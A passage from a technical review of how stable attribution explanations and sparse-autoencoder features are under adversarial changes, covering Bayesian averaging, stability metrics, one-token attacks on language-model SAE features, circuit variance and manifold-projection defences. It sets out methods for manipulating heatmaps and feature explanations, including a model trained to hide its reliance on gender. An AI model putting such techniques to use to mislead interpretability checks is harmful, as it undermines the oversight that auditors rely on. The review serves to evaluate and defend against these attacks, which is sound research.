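where the kernel $K$ measures how closely the outputs at two points are related and the $\alpha_i$ depend on the training data. If $K(x, x_i) = g(x\cdot x_i)$, the slope of each term in a direction $v$ is $\alpha_i\,g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i)$. When $v$ is at right angles to the subspace that contains the data, $v\cdot x_i = 0$ and every term vanishes. The proof also covers kernels that depend on the lengths of the two points, as those of neural networks do, and it works for any number of training examples.

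In this special case, a simpler argument also works for fully connected networks of any width. It reverses the part of each first-layer unit's incoming weights that is orthogonal to the data subspace. If the prior on these weights is Gaussian with equal variances, the reversed weights are exactly as likely as the originals. Every activation on the subspace stays the same, and so does the fit to the data, but the off-manifold component of the gradient changes sign. Because a reflection preserves volume, this is the map that the original proof needed. The argument does not carry over directly to convolutional networks, whose small filters cannot be reflected in this way, or to curved manifolds, where the right reflection changes from point to point.

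The cancellation doesn't depend on Bayesian training either. In the network of Melamed and colleagues, the part of the weights orthogonal to the data keeps its random initial value, so reflecting the initial weights also reflects the trained ones. An average over many ordinary networks with different random starts should therefore lose its off-manifold component too. Carbone and colleagues compared an average over up to 100 Bayesian networks with a single ordinary network, so their experiments can't separate the effect of Bayesian training from that of averaging. Comparing the Bayesian networks with an average over 100 ordinary networks would separate the two effects.

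Bortolussi and colleagues measured the off-manifold component in a small regression problem with two inputs and data on the line $x_1 = x_2$. The table gives the average size of the off-manifold component at 70 points on the line. The tangent component was between about 1.2 and 1.6 throughout. The noise level is the amount of random error that the Bayesian model assumes in the data.

| Hidden units | One ordinary network | Bayesian, noise level 0.1 | Bayesian, noise level 0.4 |
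|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.434 | 0.113 | 0.056 |
| 64 | 0.261 | 0.054 | 0.061 |
| 512 | 0.123 | 0.048 | 0.013 |

They attribute the decrease in the Bayesian columns to the network's width. But the data lie on a straight line through the origin, so if the prior has equal variances, the exact average is zero at every width by the reflection argument. The remaining values would then come from imperfect sampling of the posterior.

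Bortolussi and colleagues stress that individual networks can have large off-manifold components even though the average is zero, so the number of networks sampled matters. In the classifier that Bordt and colleagues studied, the tangent component supplied about a tenth of the gradient's squared length. If the off-manifold components of the sampled networks were independent and averaged to zero, the tangent share would rise to about half with 10 networks and 91% with 100. This fits the finding that larger samples gave more stable heatmaps.

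The theorem also does not prove that explanations are stable under attack, because it applies to points on the manifold and an attacked image usually lies off it. In the regression problem, the Gaussian process had no off-manifold slope on the line, but it did have one away from the line, and the size of that slope depended strongly on the assumed noise. The change in the averaged explanation between $x$ and $\tilde x$ therefore still depends on the curvature of the averaged network. The theorem also concerns gradients, and the gamma and alpha-beta rules do not reduce to gradients.

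### Whether the argument extends to hidden layers

Carbone and colleagues extend their theorem to hidden layers in a single sentence. Their proof doesn't support this, because it relies on every network in the posterior computing the same function on the manifold. Networks with identical outputs can still have different hidden activations.

For data in a linear subspace, the reflection argument partly supports the claim. Reversing the orthogonal part of the first-layer weights leaves all hidden activations on the subspace unchanged and reverses the off-manifold component of every unit's gradient. Averaging over the posterior therefore removes that component from a gradient-based hidden-representation heatmap too. The tangent component remains, but at a hidden layer it is an average over whatever features the sampled networks learned, rather than the gradient of the correct function, as it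 is at the output.

Averaging makes attributions to hidden units even less informative. Swapping units in a fully connected layer does not change the output, and a standard prior makes every ordering equally likely. If one unit detects loops and scores 2, and another does nothing and scores 0, the network with the two swapped is equally probable, so the average scores are (1, 1). Over the exact posterior, every unit in the layer has the same average score, before and after any attack. The explanation therefore cannot be manipulated, but it also does not show which feature mattered.

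Heatmaps that combine all the units in a layer avoid this problem, because the order of the units doesn't affect the sum. In practice, the units may also keep roughly the same roles across 100 samples from one HMC run, since the sampler seldom jumps to a network with its units exchanged. The average is then meaningful only because the sampler has explored just part of the posterior. Concept attributions are a cleaner solution, because each sampled network can compute its own direction for "striped" from the same pictures. The experimenter can then average the sensitivities, since they refer to the same concept in every network.

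### Scaling the change in an explanation

An overlap of 0.5 between two explanations might be more alarming if the network's hidden activations barely changed than if they changed completely. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the change in the explanation by the change in another quantity, such as the hidden activations. The paper shows why this is needed with a two-layer network that separates two rings of points. Some slightly altered points kept their label, but their hidden activations were closer to those of the other class.

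Let $e$ and $e'$ be the explanations of $x$ and a nearby point $x'$ with the same predicted label, and let $z = \varphi(x)$ and $z' = \varphi(x')$ be their hidden activations. The three measures are

$$\mathrm{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\big\|\frac{e - e'}{e}\big\|}{\max\big(\big\|\frac{x - x'}{x}\big\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)},$$

$$\mathrm{RRS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\big\|\frac{e - e'}{e}\big\|}{\max\big(\big\|\frac{z - z'}{z}\big\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)},$$

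$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\big\|\frac{e - e'}{e}\big\|}{\max\big(\|f(x) - f(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}.$$

Relative input stability (RIS) compares the percentage change in the explanation with the percentage change in the input. Relative representation stability (RRS) replaces the input change with the percentage change in the hidden activations, and relative output stability (ROS) replaces it with the change in the class scores before softmax. Division inside the norms is component by component, and the constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Despite the names, a higher value means a less stable explanation.

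All three measures apply to input-level attributions, so a low RRS does not mean that hidden features have stable scores. Suppose an attack changes the explanation by 10%, the input by 5%, the hidden activations by 2% and the class scores by 0.01. Then RIS is 2, RRS is 5 and ROS is 10 for the same change in the explanation.

Agarwal and colleagues tested seven attribution methods, including random scores as a control, on three tabular datasets on German loan applicants, criminal defendants and adults' incomes. They used logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. They made 50 copies of each of 100 test records, with small changes that were random rather than adversarial. The median RIS was lower than the median RRS and ROS for every method. They explain that the input differences strongly influence RIS. The ranking therefore reflects the different denominators and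 does not show that explanations are more stable at the input.

SmoothGrad was the most stable method on the representation and output measures, by 12.7% on average. This result is consistent with its resistance to attack in experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Heo and colleagues, but it does not show how stability varies with layer depth.

Agarwal and colleagues also try to connect the measures with a bound:

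$$\mathrm{RIS} < L_1\,\frac{\|\varphi(x)\|}{\|x\|}\,\mathrm{RRS}.$$

$L_1$ is the largest factor by which the first layer can magnify a change in its input. The bound held in all of the paper's experiments, but it is not true in general. The proof replaces the length of a change with the vector's length times its componentwise percentage change, and this product can be far larger than the length of the change when a component is close to zero.

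For example, let the hidden layer compute the sum and difference of two inputs, so that $x = (1, 0.9)$ gives $z = (1.9, 0.1)$ and $L_1 = \sqrt{2}$. Raising the first input by 0.1 changes the inputs by 10% and 0%, but the hidden units by 5% and 100%. If the explanation changes by a proportion $r$, RIS is $10r$, while the right-hand side of the bound is only about $2r$.

Dividing by the change in hidden activations can also hide a successful attack. If two attacks change the heatmap equally, the one that disturbs the hidden layer more gets a lower RRS and looks less harmful. This is sensible when checking whether the explanation follows the network's computation. But a doctor who relies on the heatmap cares about how much it changed, which top-k overlap measures more directly.

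### Later layer-by-layer tests

Later studies have measured attributions at hidden layers but have not settled how attacks affect them at different depths. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2023) collects attributions at the relevant units of a chosen layer, using LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Its causal explanations were more stable under local changes to the input than those of seven other methods. Because the study compares methods at a given layer, it does not show how one method's stability varies across layers.

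In language models, *Decomposed Trust* (2025) gives each layer $i$ a single score based on its activations $h_i$ and the gradient of the loss $\ell$, and compares ordinary text with adversarial text:

$$a_i = \left\|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i}\,h_i\right\|_2, \qquad \Delta_i = \big|a_i^{\text{clean}} - a_i^{\text{adv}}\big|.$$

A large $\Delta_i$ means that the attack changed the layer's overall influence, but $\Delta_i$ can be small even when the attack changes which units mattered. For example, if two units' contributions change from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the length of the contribution vector stays at 5 and $\Delta_i$ is zero, although the top-ranked unit has changed. The layers' raw scores can also differ in scale, so dividing $\Delta_i$ by $a_i^{\text{clean}}$ would make comparisons across layers fairer.

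*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) finds a clear pattern with depth in language models, but without testing an attack. For each layer, it builds a graph of the internal features that contribute to a concept. It then measures the overlap between neighbouring layers' graphs as the number of features in both divided by the number in either. This overlap was low in the early layers and settled at about 0.9 from layers 8 to 12 onwards, so choosing a neighbouring layer changes a late-layer explanation very little. However, both graphs came from the same prompt, so the result doesn't show that either would survive a change to the prompt.

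Attribution scores can vary between runs even when the input and layer stay the same. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran methods such as LIME and SHAP 50 times on the same record. On two of their four datasets, SHAP gave practically identical scores every time, while LIME's scores varied more. Researchers testing an attack on a randomised method need to measure this variation without the attack, or they will count ordinary differences between runs as damage from it.

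The choice of formula can greatly affect stability even when the layer stays fixed. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tests input-level methods on ImageNet with an attack that maximises the change in the heatmap while preserving the predicted class. Its modified form of Integrated Gradients was the most stable method on every network and measure, and on average was about 90 times more stable than the next-best method. On two of the three measures, it was more stable under attack than any competing method was under random noise.

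## Whether the network or its feature dictionary is unstable

When an attack changes a feature-level explanation, the network's activations may have changed substantially, or the tool that converts them into features may have amplified a small change. Researchers can study these two causes separately in language models, where the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They train the SAE after the network, so they can change the feature dictionary without changing the network.

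### How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into features

At each layer, a language model holds a vector of activations $h$ for every token of the text. An SAE encodes this vector as a list of feature activations $z$ and then decodes the list to rebuild the vector:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder scores each feature with a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The function $\phi$ sets most scores to zero, and the features left above zero are active. Each column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by their activations. Training brings $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping few features active. The dictionary typically has many times more features than $h$ has components.

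SAEs differ in their choice of $\phi$. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ highest scores, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature. Both impose a cutoff, so a feature close to it can switch on or off after a tiny change. Suppose $k = 2$ and four features score 5.00, 3.02, 3.00 and 0.50, so the first two are active. If rewording the sentence changes the middle scores to 3.00 and 3.02, the third feature replaces the second, and half of the explanation changes even though $h$ has hardly moved.

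### Changing one token

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) measures how far an attacker can change the active features by altering one token. The experiments used JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B and a TopK SAE on Llama3-8B, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 131,000 features. The main results come from layer 30 of 42 in Gemma2-9B.

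The texts came from four datasets: harmful and harmless instructions (AdvBench), business and sports headlines (AG News), positive and negative film reviews (SST2), and generated sentences about the arts and the sciences. For each model and dataset, Li and colleagues chose 200 pairs of unrelated texts. They added "The previous sentence is about" to the end of each text so that the activations at the end would reflect its meaning, and read the features from those activations.

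An automated search with access to the model and the SAE then replaced one token or added one at the end. Li and colleagues measured the overlap between the $k$ most active features, where $k$ is the number of features active in the unrelated text of the pair. They averaged the results over every position in the text, so an attacker who picked the best position would do better than these averages.

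Searching only for edits that changed the features reduced their overlap with the original features to roughly 20–30%. A search for edits that brought the features closer to those of the unrelated text nearly doubled the overlap with that text's features. For example, changing "sales" to "defenses" in the headline "Federated sales decline in August" raised its feature overlap with a headline about a runner from 27% to 61%.

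Random overlap is negligible in a dictionary of 131,000 features, but unrelated texts still share some features, perhaps partly because of the added words. Li and colleagues selected pairs of unrelated texts with an overlap below 30%, or 35% for Gemma2-2B. So after the first kind of attack, a text shared about as few features with its original as with one of these unrelated texts.

Li and colleagues also tried to switch individual features on or off, choosing five per text. They succeeded with over 60% of the selected features, and with about 90% when the aim was to turn an active feature off. Their search consistently failed to turn on the features that a text activated least. They suspect that many of these are dead features, which no text activates.

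Ordinary rewording can change a good part of the list, even without an attacker. Li and colleagues had another language model write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym, and the average overlap fell to between 66% and 73%. The synonyms never switched any of the features selected for this test, which were those the text activated most or least. Ordinary rewording therefore seems to disturb mainly the weaker features.

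Changing one token can change a text's meaning considerably. Li and colleagues assume that the number of changed tokens roughly tracks the change in meaning, but adding the word "not" is an exception. Some of their headlines have only five tokens, so replacing one alters a fifth of the text, and the features of a good dictionary should reflect that change.

### The probe control

Li and colleagues used linear probes to test whether the model's activations had lost the meaning of the text. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and classifies a concept as present if the sum exceeds a cutoff. They trained one probe for each model and dataset, for instance to detect whether a headline was about business. Every probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. The researchers then ran each probe on 600 attacked texts. The table shows the increase, in percentage points,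 in the share of texts in which the probe missed the concept.

| Model | Harmful instruction | Business headline | Positive review | Arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The broad concept was still easy to read from the activations, even where most of the active features had changed. Li and colleagues also asked the models to summarise the altered texts, and the summaries rarely reflected the inserted tokens. They conclude that the attacks barely affect the model's own representation, which would mean that the dictionary is unstable rather than the network.

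The control does not fully support that conclusion, because a probe responds to only one direction in activation space. If its weights are (1, 0, 0) and its cutoff is 0, then activations of (3, 2, 0) and (2.8, 0, 2) both count as "business", with scores of 3 and 2.8, even though the other two components have changed completely. The SAE's features depend on thousands of directions, so they could reflect a real change in the activations that the probe cannot detect.

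The comparison also favours the probe because the search attacked only the features. The attacks on concept bottleneck models showed how much the choice of target matters. A search aimed at the probe might do far better than 4.5 points.

A fairer control would be to train a second probe on the SAE features and run both probes on the attacked texts. If only the SAE probe failed, the SAE would have lost information that was still present in the network. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) makes a related comparison without an attack. It finds that probes trained on SAE features generalise substantially worse to unfamiliar data than probes trained on the raw activations, which supports the view that the dictionary is unstable.

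Some of Li and colleagues' examples suggest that the activations changed too. In the headline "Colgate to cut workforce", replacing "to" with "mycelium" moved one feature from 4th place to 1,247th. A near-tie at the cutoff can't explain a drop that large. The feature's score is a weighted sum of the activations, so the activations must have changed along the feature's encoder direction, though a modest change would be enough if the encoder weights are large.

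The decoder offers a way to measure how much of the change belongs to each. Write $h'$, $z'$ and $\hat h'$ for the values after the attack. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|W_{\text{dec}}(z - z')\| \;\le\; \|h - h'\| + \|h - \hat h\| + \|h' - \hat h'\|.$$

The left-hand side is the change in the rebuilt activations. If the original activations barely changed and the SAE rebuilds both vectors well, the right-hand side is small, and the features that dropped out must add up to nearly the same vector as those that replaced them. In that case, the attack has replaced one description of the activations with an equivalent one. If the left-hand side is large, either the original activations changed substantially or the SAE rebuilt at least one of the two vectors badly, and the terms on the right show which.

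### Opposite trends with depth

Li and colleagues repeated the attacks at several depths in Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B, using the AdvBench instructions. In deeper layers, the search was worse at imitating an unrelated text but better at moving away from the original. They suggest that deep layers hold more abstract and distributed representations, which one token can easily disrupt but not easily steer towards a chosen target.

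Both trends may occur because any two different texts share fewer features in deeper layers. Overlap after the attack fell with depth both when the attacker was imitating another text, where low overlap counts as failure, and when the attacker was moving away from the original, where it counts as success. Overlap between the unrelated texts before any attack also fell with depth. In image networks, the activations of clean and attacked images likewise grew less alike with depth. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker imitation in deep layers to the language model and not to the SAEs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that their attacks leave the model's representation nearly unchanged.

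Tests with typos also suggest that the network shifts. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), a small GPT-2 model activated nearly 30% more SAE features at layer 6 when every word of the prompt contained a typo. But part of the increase may come from prompt length, because a misspelled word usually splits into more tokens and the count covers the whole prompt.

### Changing the dictionary while the network stays fixed

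The cleanest evidence that the dictionary is unstable comes from experiments that hold the network constant. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that about 70% of features differ between two SAEs trained on the same model and data from different random starts. The paper attributes part of this disagreement to a few enormous activations. Training the SAEs after removing the direction these activations dominate raised agreement on the top 50 features to between 73% and 99.5%, but only 44% to 68% of features recurred across the whole dictionary.

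*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) varied the SAE's cutoff instead. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 and measured how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. Features active at least half the time nearly always stayed active. The table shows the results for rare features (active between 0.5% and 5% of the time), averaged over three dictionary sizes. A text counts as close to the cutoff if the scores ranked $k$ and $k+1$ differ by less than 0.01.

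| Features kept ($k$) | Rare features that survive a paraphrase | Texts close to the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

The network and the paraphrases were the same in every row, so the choice of $k$ alone accounted for a drop of 15 percentage points. Dictionary size made a difference of only 2 points. A larger $k$ also made the SAE reconstruct the activations more accurately, so choosing an SAE by reconstruction, the usual measure of quality, would tend to favor one with less stable rare features.

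Features closer to the cutoff were more likely to drop out. With $k = 128$, those nearest the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6%. In one case, a feature fell from rank 128 to rank 155, a far smaller drop than the one in the Colgate headline. Paraphrases seem to remove barely active features, whereas an attack can remove the strongest ones.

Huang and colleagues then retrained the SAE with a penalty whenever a feature active on a text fell below its competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, the survival rate of rare features rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, and the SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as before. The same change raised survival by 1.7 points for a Qwen model but lowered it by 0.8 points for a Gemma model, so it isn't a general remedy. Their test averages the activations over all the tokens of a text, but the SAE learns mostly from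 single tokens, so survival rates may differ in ordinary use.

A feature can also fail to activate on text that matches its name. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used a language model to write new texts similar to those that activated a feature, then checked whether the feature activated on them. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples. These failures are a minority, but Tian and colleagues had excluded the rarest features, which Huang and colleagues found to be the least stable. One known cause is absorption, in which, for example, a feature for mathematics does not activate because a narrower feature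 for algebra activates instead.

An unstable dictionary does not necessarily make the model easier to attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) found that replacing a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them made language models more resistant to attacks on their output.

### Active features and influential features

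All of these results concern which features are active. An attribution also depends on how the output responds to them. At the SAE's layer, gradient times activation gives feature $i$ the score

$$a_i = z_i\,\big(d_i \cdot \nabla_h f\big),$$

where $f$ is the model's score for its chosen next token. Suppose features A and B have activations of 5 and 0.2, and the output responds to them at rates of 1 and 0. Their attributions are 5 and 0. If B switches off, half of the active features are gone but no attribution has changed. If both stay active and the rate for A changes from 1 to −1, the active features overlap perfectly while A's attribution goes from 5 to −5. Li and colleagues' results could therefore overstate or understate the instability of attributions.

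*Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured the instability of the network and of its feature dictionary separately in attribution graphs, which trace influence from the prompt through internal features to the answer. The features come from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what a layer computes. According to *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025), the graph for one short factual prompt routinely contains 600 to 5,000 features, and the method holds the model's attention fixed, so a graph can't show how a changed prompt would redirect attention.

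Shimgekar and colleagues added a single word, such as "please", "banana" or an insult, to exam questions and built graphs for three small models. They sorted the features by how much their activation varied across the added words, then compared the steadiest and most variable quarters with randomly chosen features.

| Features | Average change in activation | Average change in influence |
|---|---|---|
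| Steadiest quarter | 41% | 40% |
| Random | 122% | 45% |
| Most variable quarter | 202% | 49% |

The sorting determines the order of the activation column, but the influence column is informative. The most variable features changed five times as much in activation as the steadiest ones, but only slightly more in influence. The stability of a feature's activation is therefore a poor guide to the stability of its attribution. The percentages need some caution because many features start with activations close to zero, where a small absolute change is a large percentage change.

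Adding a random word also cut Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 24% to 16%, so some of the changes in the graphs correctly reflect a change in the model's behaviour.

### Circuits under resampling and rewording

A circuit is a small set of a network's components, and the connections between them, that is enough to perform a task. Researchers find one by scoring every connection and keeping those with the highest scores. They usually compare two circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. For circuits of equal size, the 70% overlap that remained after Li and colleagues' synonym substitutions would be a Jaccard index of 0.54. The studies below resample or reword the prompts without searching for the worst change, so an attacker could probably do more damage.

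Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, come closest to separating the network's instability from the tool's. In GPT-2 small, they measured the exact effect of each connection by replacing its activation and rerunning the model. The standard deviation of this effect across prompts for the same task was often close to half its mean, and this variation comes from the network itself. The fast gradient-based estimate that researchers normally use added variation of its own, and its standard deviation often exceeded its mean.

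Méloux and colleagues found that circuits across three models had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 when they resampled the prompts and 0.80 when they paraphrased them. Changing the tool's settings could alter the circuits more than either. In a Llama model, two changes to the settings on the same data produced a circuit whose Jaccard index with the typical circuit was only 0.09.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reduced the differences between resamples by replacing the standard score with a better one, Dhamdhere and colleagues' conductance. The standard score multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient, while conductance weights the gradient at each step by the change at that step. Circuits still differed when the prompts were reworded. When GPT-2 small had to match verbs to singular or plural subjects, the sentence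 templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model itself uses different circuits for different templates.

Low overlap between circuits doesn't alone establish that a network is using different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a sequence-copying task, using common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. The circuits looked different, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, they trained small models to use two different rules, and the tests did detect the difference. They studied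 connections between whole components, but not the features inside them.

The size of the rewording also matters. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording the instruction changed a circuit about as much as resampling the data did. For one task in a Qwen model, the Jaccard index was 0.75 after rewording, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 between two halves of the same data. *Query Circuits* (2025) attributes differences between paraphrases to the selection step. The scores follow similar patterns, but small differences in them considerably change which connections are selected. TopK SAEs lose their rare features in a similar way.

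Feature circuits also seem to have a core that varies less than the rest. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* finds that the graphs behind a concept differ at the periphery from prompt to prompt, but the most predictive features appear 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

Combining features gives more stable results than listing them. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds circuits of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B from two different samples of texts. The two circuits' connections had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. The averaged directions of their features had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and steering the model with either direction had nearly the same effect. The averaged direction is therefore a dependable way to change the model's behaviour, but it doesn't identify the individual features that a reader of an attribution wants to know.

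## Whether bringing gradients back to the manifold restores stability

If attributions are easy to manipulate because the data don't determine the off-manifold component of the gradient, removing that component should make manipulation harder. Some researchers remove it from the explanation without changing the model. Others train the model to have a smaller off-manifold gradient component, which requires the cooperation of whoever trains the model.

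### Projecting the explanation

Anders and colleagues replace the gradient with its tangent component:

$$\hat A(x) = P\,\nabla f(x).$$

If two models have the same outputs on the data manifold, their gradients have the same tangent component there. Their projected explanations are therefore the same, however much their full gradients differ.

In the loan example, projection subtracts the part of the weights $w$ that points along $n = (0, 0.4, -1)$, the direction perpendicular to the plane of possible applicants:

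$$Pw = w - \frac{w\cdot n}{n\cdot n}\,n.$$

For the original weights (0.9, 0.1, 0), $w\cdot n$ is 0.04 and $n\cdot n$ is 1.16. The projection subtracts 0.0345 times $n$ and leaves about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). For the manipulated weights (0.9, 400.1, −1000), it subtracts 1,000.0345 times $n$ and leaves exactly the same vector. Gender makes up 88% of the projected explanation for both models.

For input times gradient, Anders and colleagues project the gradient first and then multiply by the input. Integrated Gradients is harder to adapt because most points on the line from the baseline to the input may lie off the manifold, where there is no tangent space to project onto. Anders and colleagues use the tangent space at $x$ for the whole line and report that this works better in practice. The guarantee doesn't cover this approach, because two models that agree on the manifold can still differ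 at points on the line that lie off it.

### Estimating the tangent space

Nobody has a formula for the manifold of natural images, so $P$ has to come from data. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues found each image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted the flat surface that passes closest to them. If the perpendicular unit vectors $q_1, \dots, q_d$ span that surface, the projection is

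$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i\,q_i^\top.$$

They set $d$ to 30 after checking how well the surface reconstructed the images.

This method failed on CIFAR-10 because a photograph's nearest neighbours in pixel space were not slight variations of it. Anders and colleagues used an autoencoder instead. Its decoder turns a short code into an image, and each column of the decoder's Jacobian gives the direction in which the image moves when one number in the code changes. A singular value decomposition of the Jacobian then finds the $d$ perpendicular directions in which the image moves most. They prove that these directions span the tangent space if the autoencoder rebuilds every image perfectly and its decoder produces only images on the manifold, but real autoencoders do neither, so the proof does not cover them. The procedure took about 48 hours on four GPUs for CIFAR-10, and they expect larger datasets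 such as ImageNet to be difficult.

A small error in the estimated tangent space can let a large manipulation survive projection. For example, if the bank's auditor misjudges the tax rate because of imperfect records, the estimated plane tilts.

| Estimated tax rate | Original model, projected | Manipulated model, projected | Gender's share, manipulated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.400 (correct) | (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) | (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) | 88% |
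| 0.401 | (0.9, 0.086, 0.035) | (0.9, −0.775, −0.311) | 45% |
| 0.410 | (0.9, 0.086, 0.035) | (0.9, −8.475, −3.475) | 7% |

An estimate of 0.41 tilts the plane by only half a degree. The off-manifold component still gets through, multiplied by the sine of that angle, and the bank made this component more than a thousand times as long as the original weights. But noisy records would also limit the bank to a multiple much smaller than 1,000.

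### Attacks on the projected map

An adversary who knows about the projection can train the model to falsify the projected map directly. Anders and colleagues tried this on FashionMNIST, again with the drawing of a 42 as the target. The projected explanations were considerably more robust than the unprojected ones, even when the researchers more than doubled the weight of the manipulation term in the loss.

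The choice of target made this test easier for the defence. A projected map can contain only combinations of 30 directions out of 784, and on average only about a fifth of an unrelated picture's length lies in such a subspace ($\sqrt{30/784} \approx 0.2$), so the 42 could hardly have appeared whatever the adversary did to the weights. A more realistic adversary would try to hide one important region or swap the importance of two strokes.

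The fitted surface has 30 dimensions. If the MNIST manifold has 13, the upper end of the range Pope and colleagues found, the data leave at least 17 of the surface's directions undetermined, and the adversary can set the slopes in those directions freely. If the manifold has 97, as the diffusion-model estimate suggests, the projection discards at least 67 directions that the data do determine.

Anders and colleagues tested projection only against manipulated models. It need not stop an attacker who changes the input. Suppose the data lie on the plane $x_3 = 0$ and the model computes

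$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 100\,x_3\,(x_2 - x_1).$$

At (1, 1, 0) the gradient is (1, 1, 0), which lies in the plane. If the attacker raises $x_3$ by 0.01, the output is still 2, but the gradient becomes (0, 2, 0), which moves all the credit to the second component. Projection doesn't undo this, because the new gradient also lies in the plane. The data determine the tangent component only at points on the manifold, and the attacked input is off the manifold.

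### Integrating along the manifold

Moving the attacked input back to the manifold before explaining it would solve this example. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, do something similar with a variational autoencoder. They encode the image and the baseline, connect the two codes by a path $\gamma(t)$, and integrate the classifier's gradient over the decoded images along that path:

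$$\mathrm{MIG}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(g(\gamma(t)))}{\partial g_j}\,\frac{\partial g_j(\gamma(t))}{\partial t}\,dt,$$

where $g$ is the decoder. The scores add up to the difference in output between the rebuilt image and the rebuilt baseline, so the method keeps completeness.

The path is the shortest one along the decoder's surface. To find it, they start with a straight line of codes $z_0, \dots, z_T$, hold the ends fixed and adjust the codes in between to minimise

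$$\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\|g(z_{i+1}) - g(z_i)\|^2,$$

so that each decoded picture differs as little as possible from the last. In ordinary Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, the whole photograph brightens at once. Along the new path for a picture of a dog, the area around the nose appeared first. The autoencoder couldn't otherwise reproduce a plain black or white baseline, so Zaher and colleagues added such images to its training data.

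They tested the method on photographs of pets and flowers, using the attack that makes one image's heatmap imitate another's. The table gives the structural similarity between the heatmaps before and after the attack. "Smoothed" means Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image.

| Photographs and network | Integrated Gradients | Smoothed | Manifold path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, VGG-16 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
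| Pets, ResNet-18 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Pets, InceptionV1 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Flowers, VGG-16 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Flowers, ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Flowers, InceptionV1 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

These are large gains, but the attack was aimed at ordinary Integrated Gradients. They show that images designed to fool one method fail to fool another, which is much weaker evidence of robustness than resisting an attack designed against the method being tested. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks could target their method.

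It is also unclear how much the path contributes. The encoder and decoder tend to remove small disturbances from an image, so ordinary Integrated Gradients might be nearly as stable if applied to the rebuilt image. Zaher and colleagues visually compared their heatmaps with those from a straight line between the codes, which uses the same autoencoder, but they left that method out of the attack results. Including it would have separated the effect of the autoencoder from that of the shortest path.

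The learned surface could have a twelfth as many dimensions as the input space, since each code has 64 × 12 × 12 = 9,216 numbers and each image has 110,592. An attacker could therefore search over codes instead of pixels and still have thousands of directions to choose from. The classifier under test was also trained on reconstructed photographs, so the results may not carry over to one trained on the originals.

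### Removing features without leaving the data

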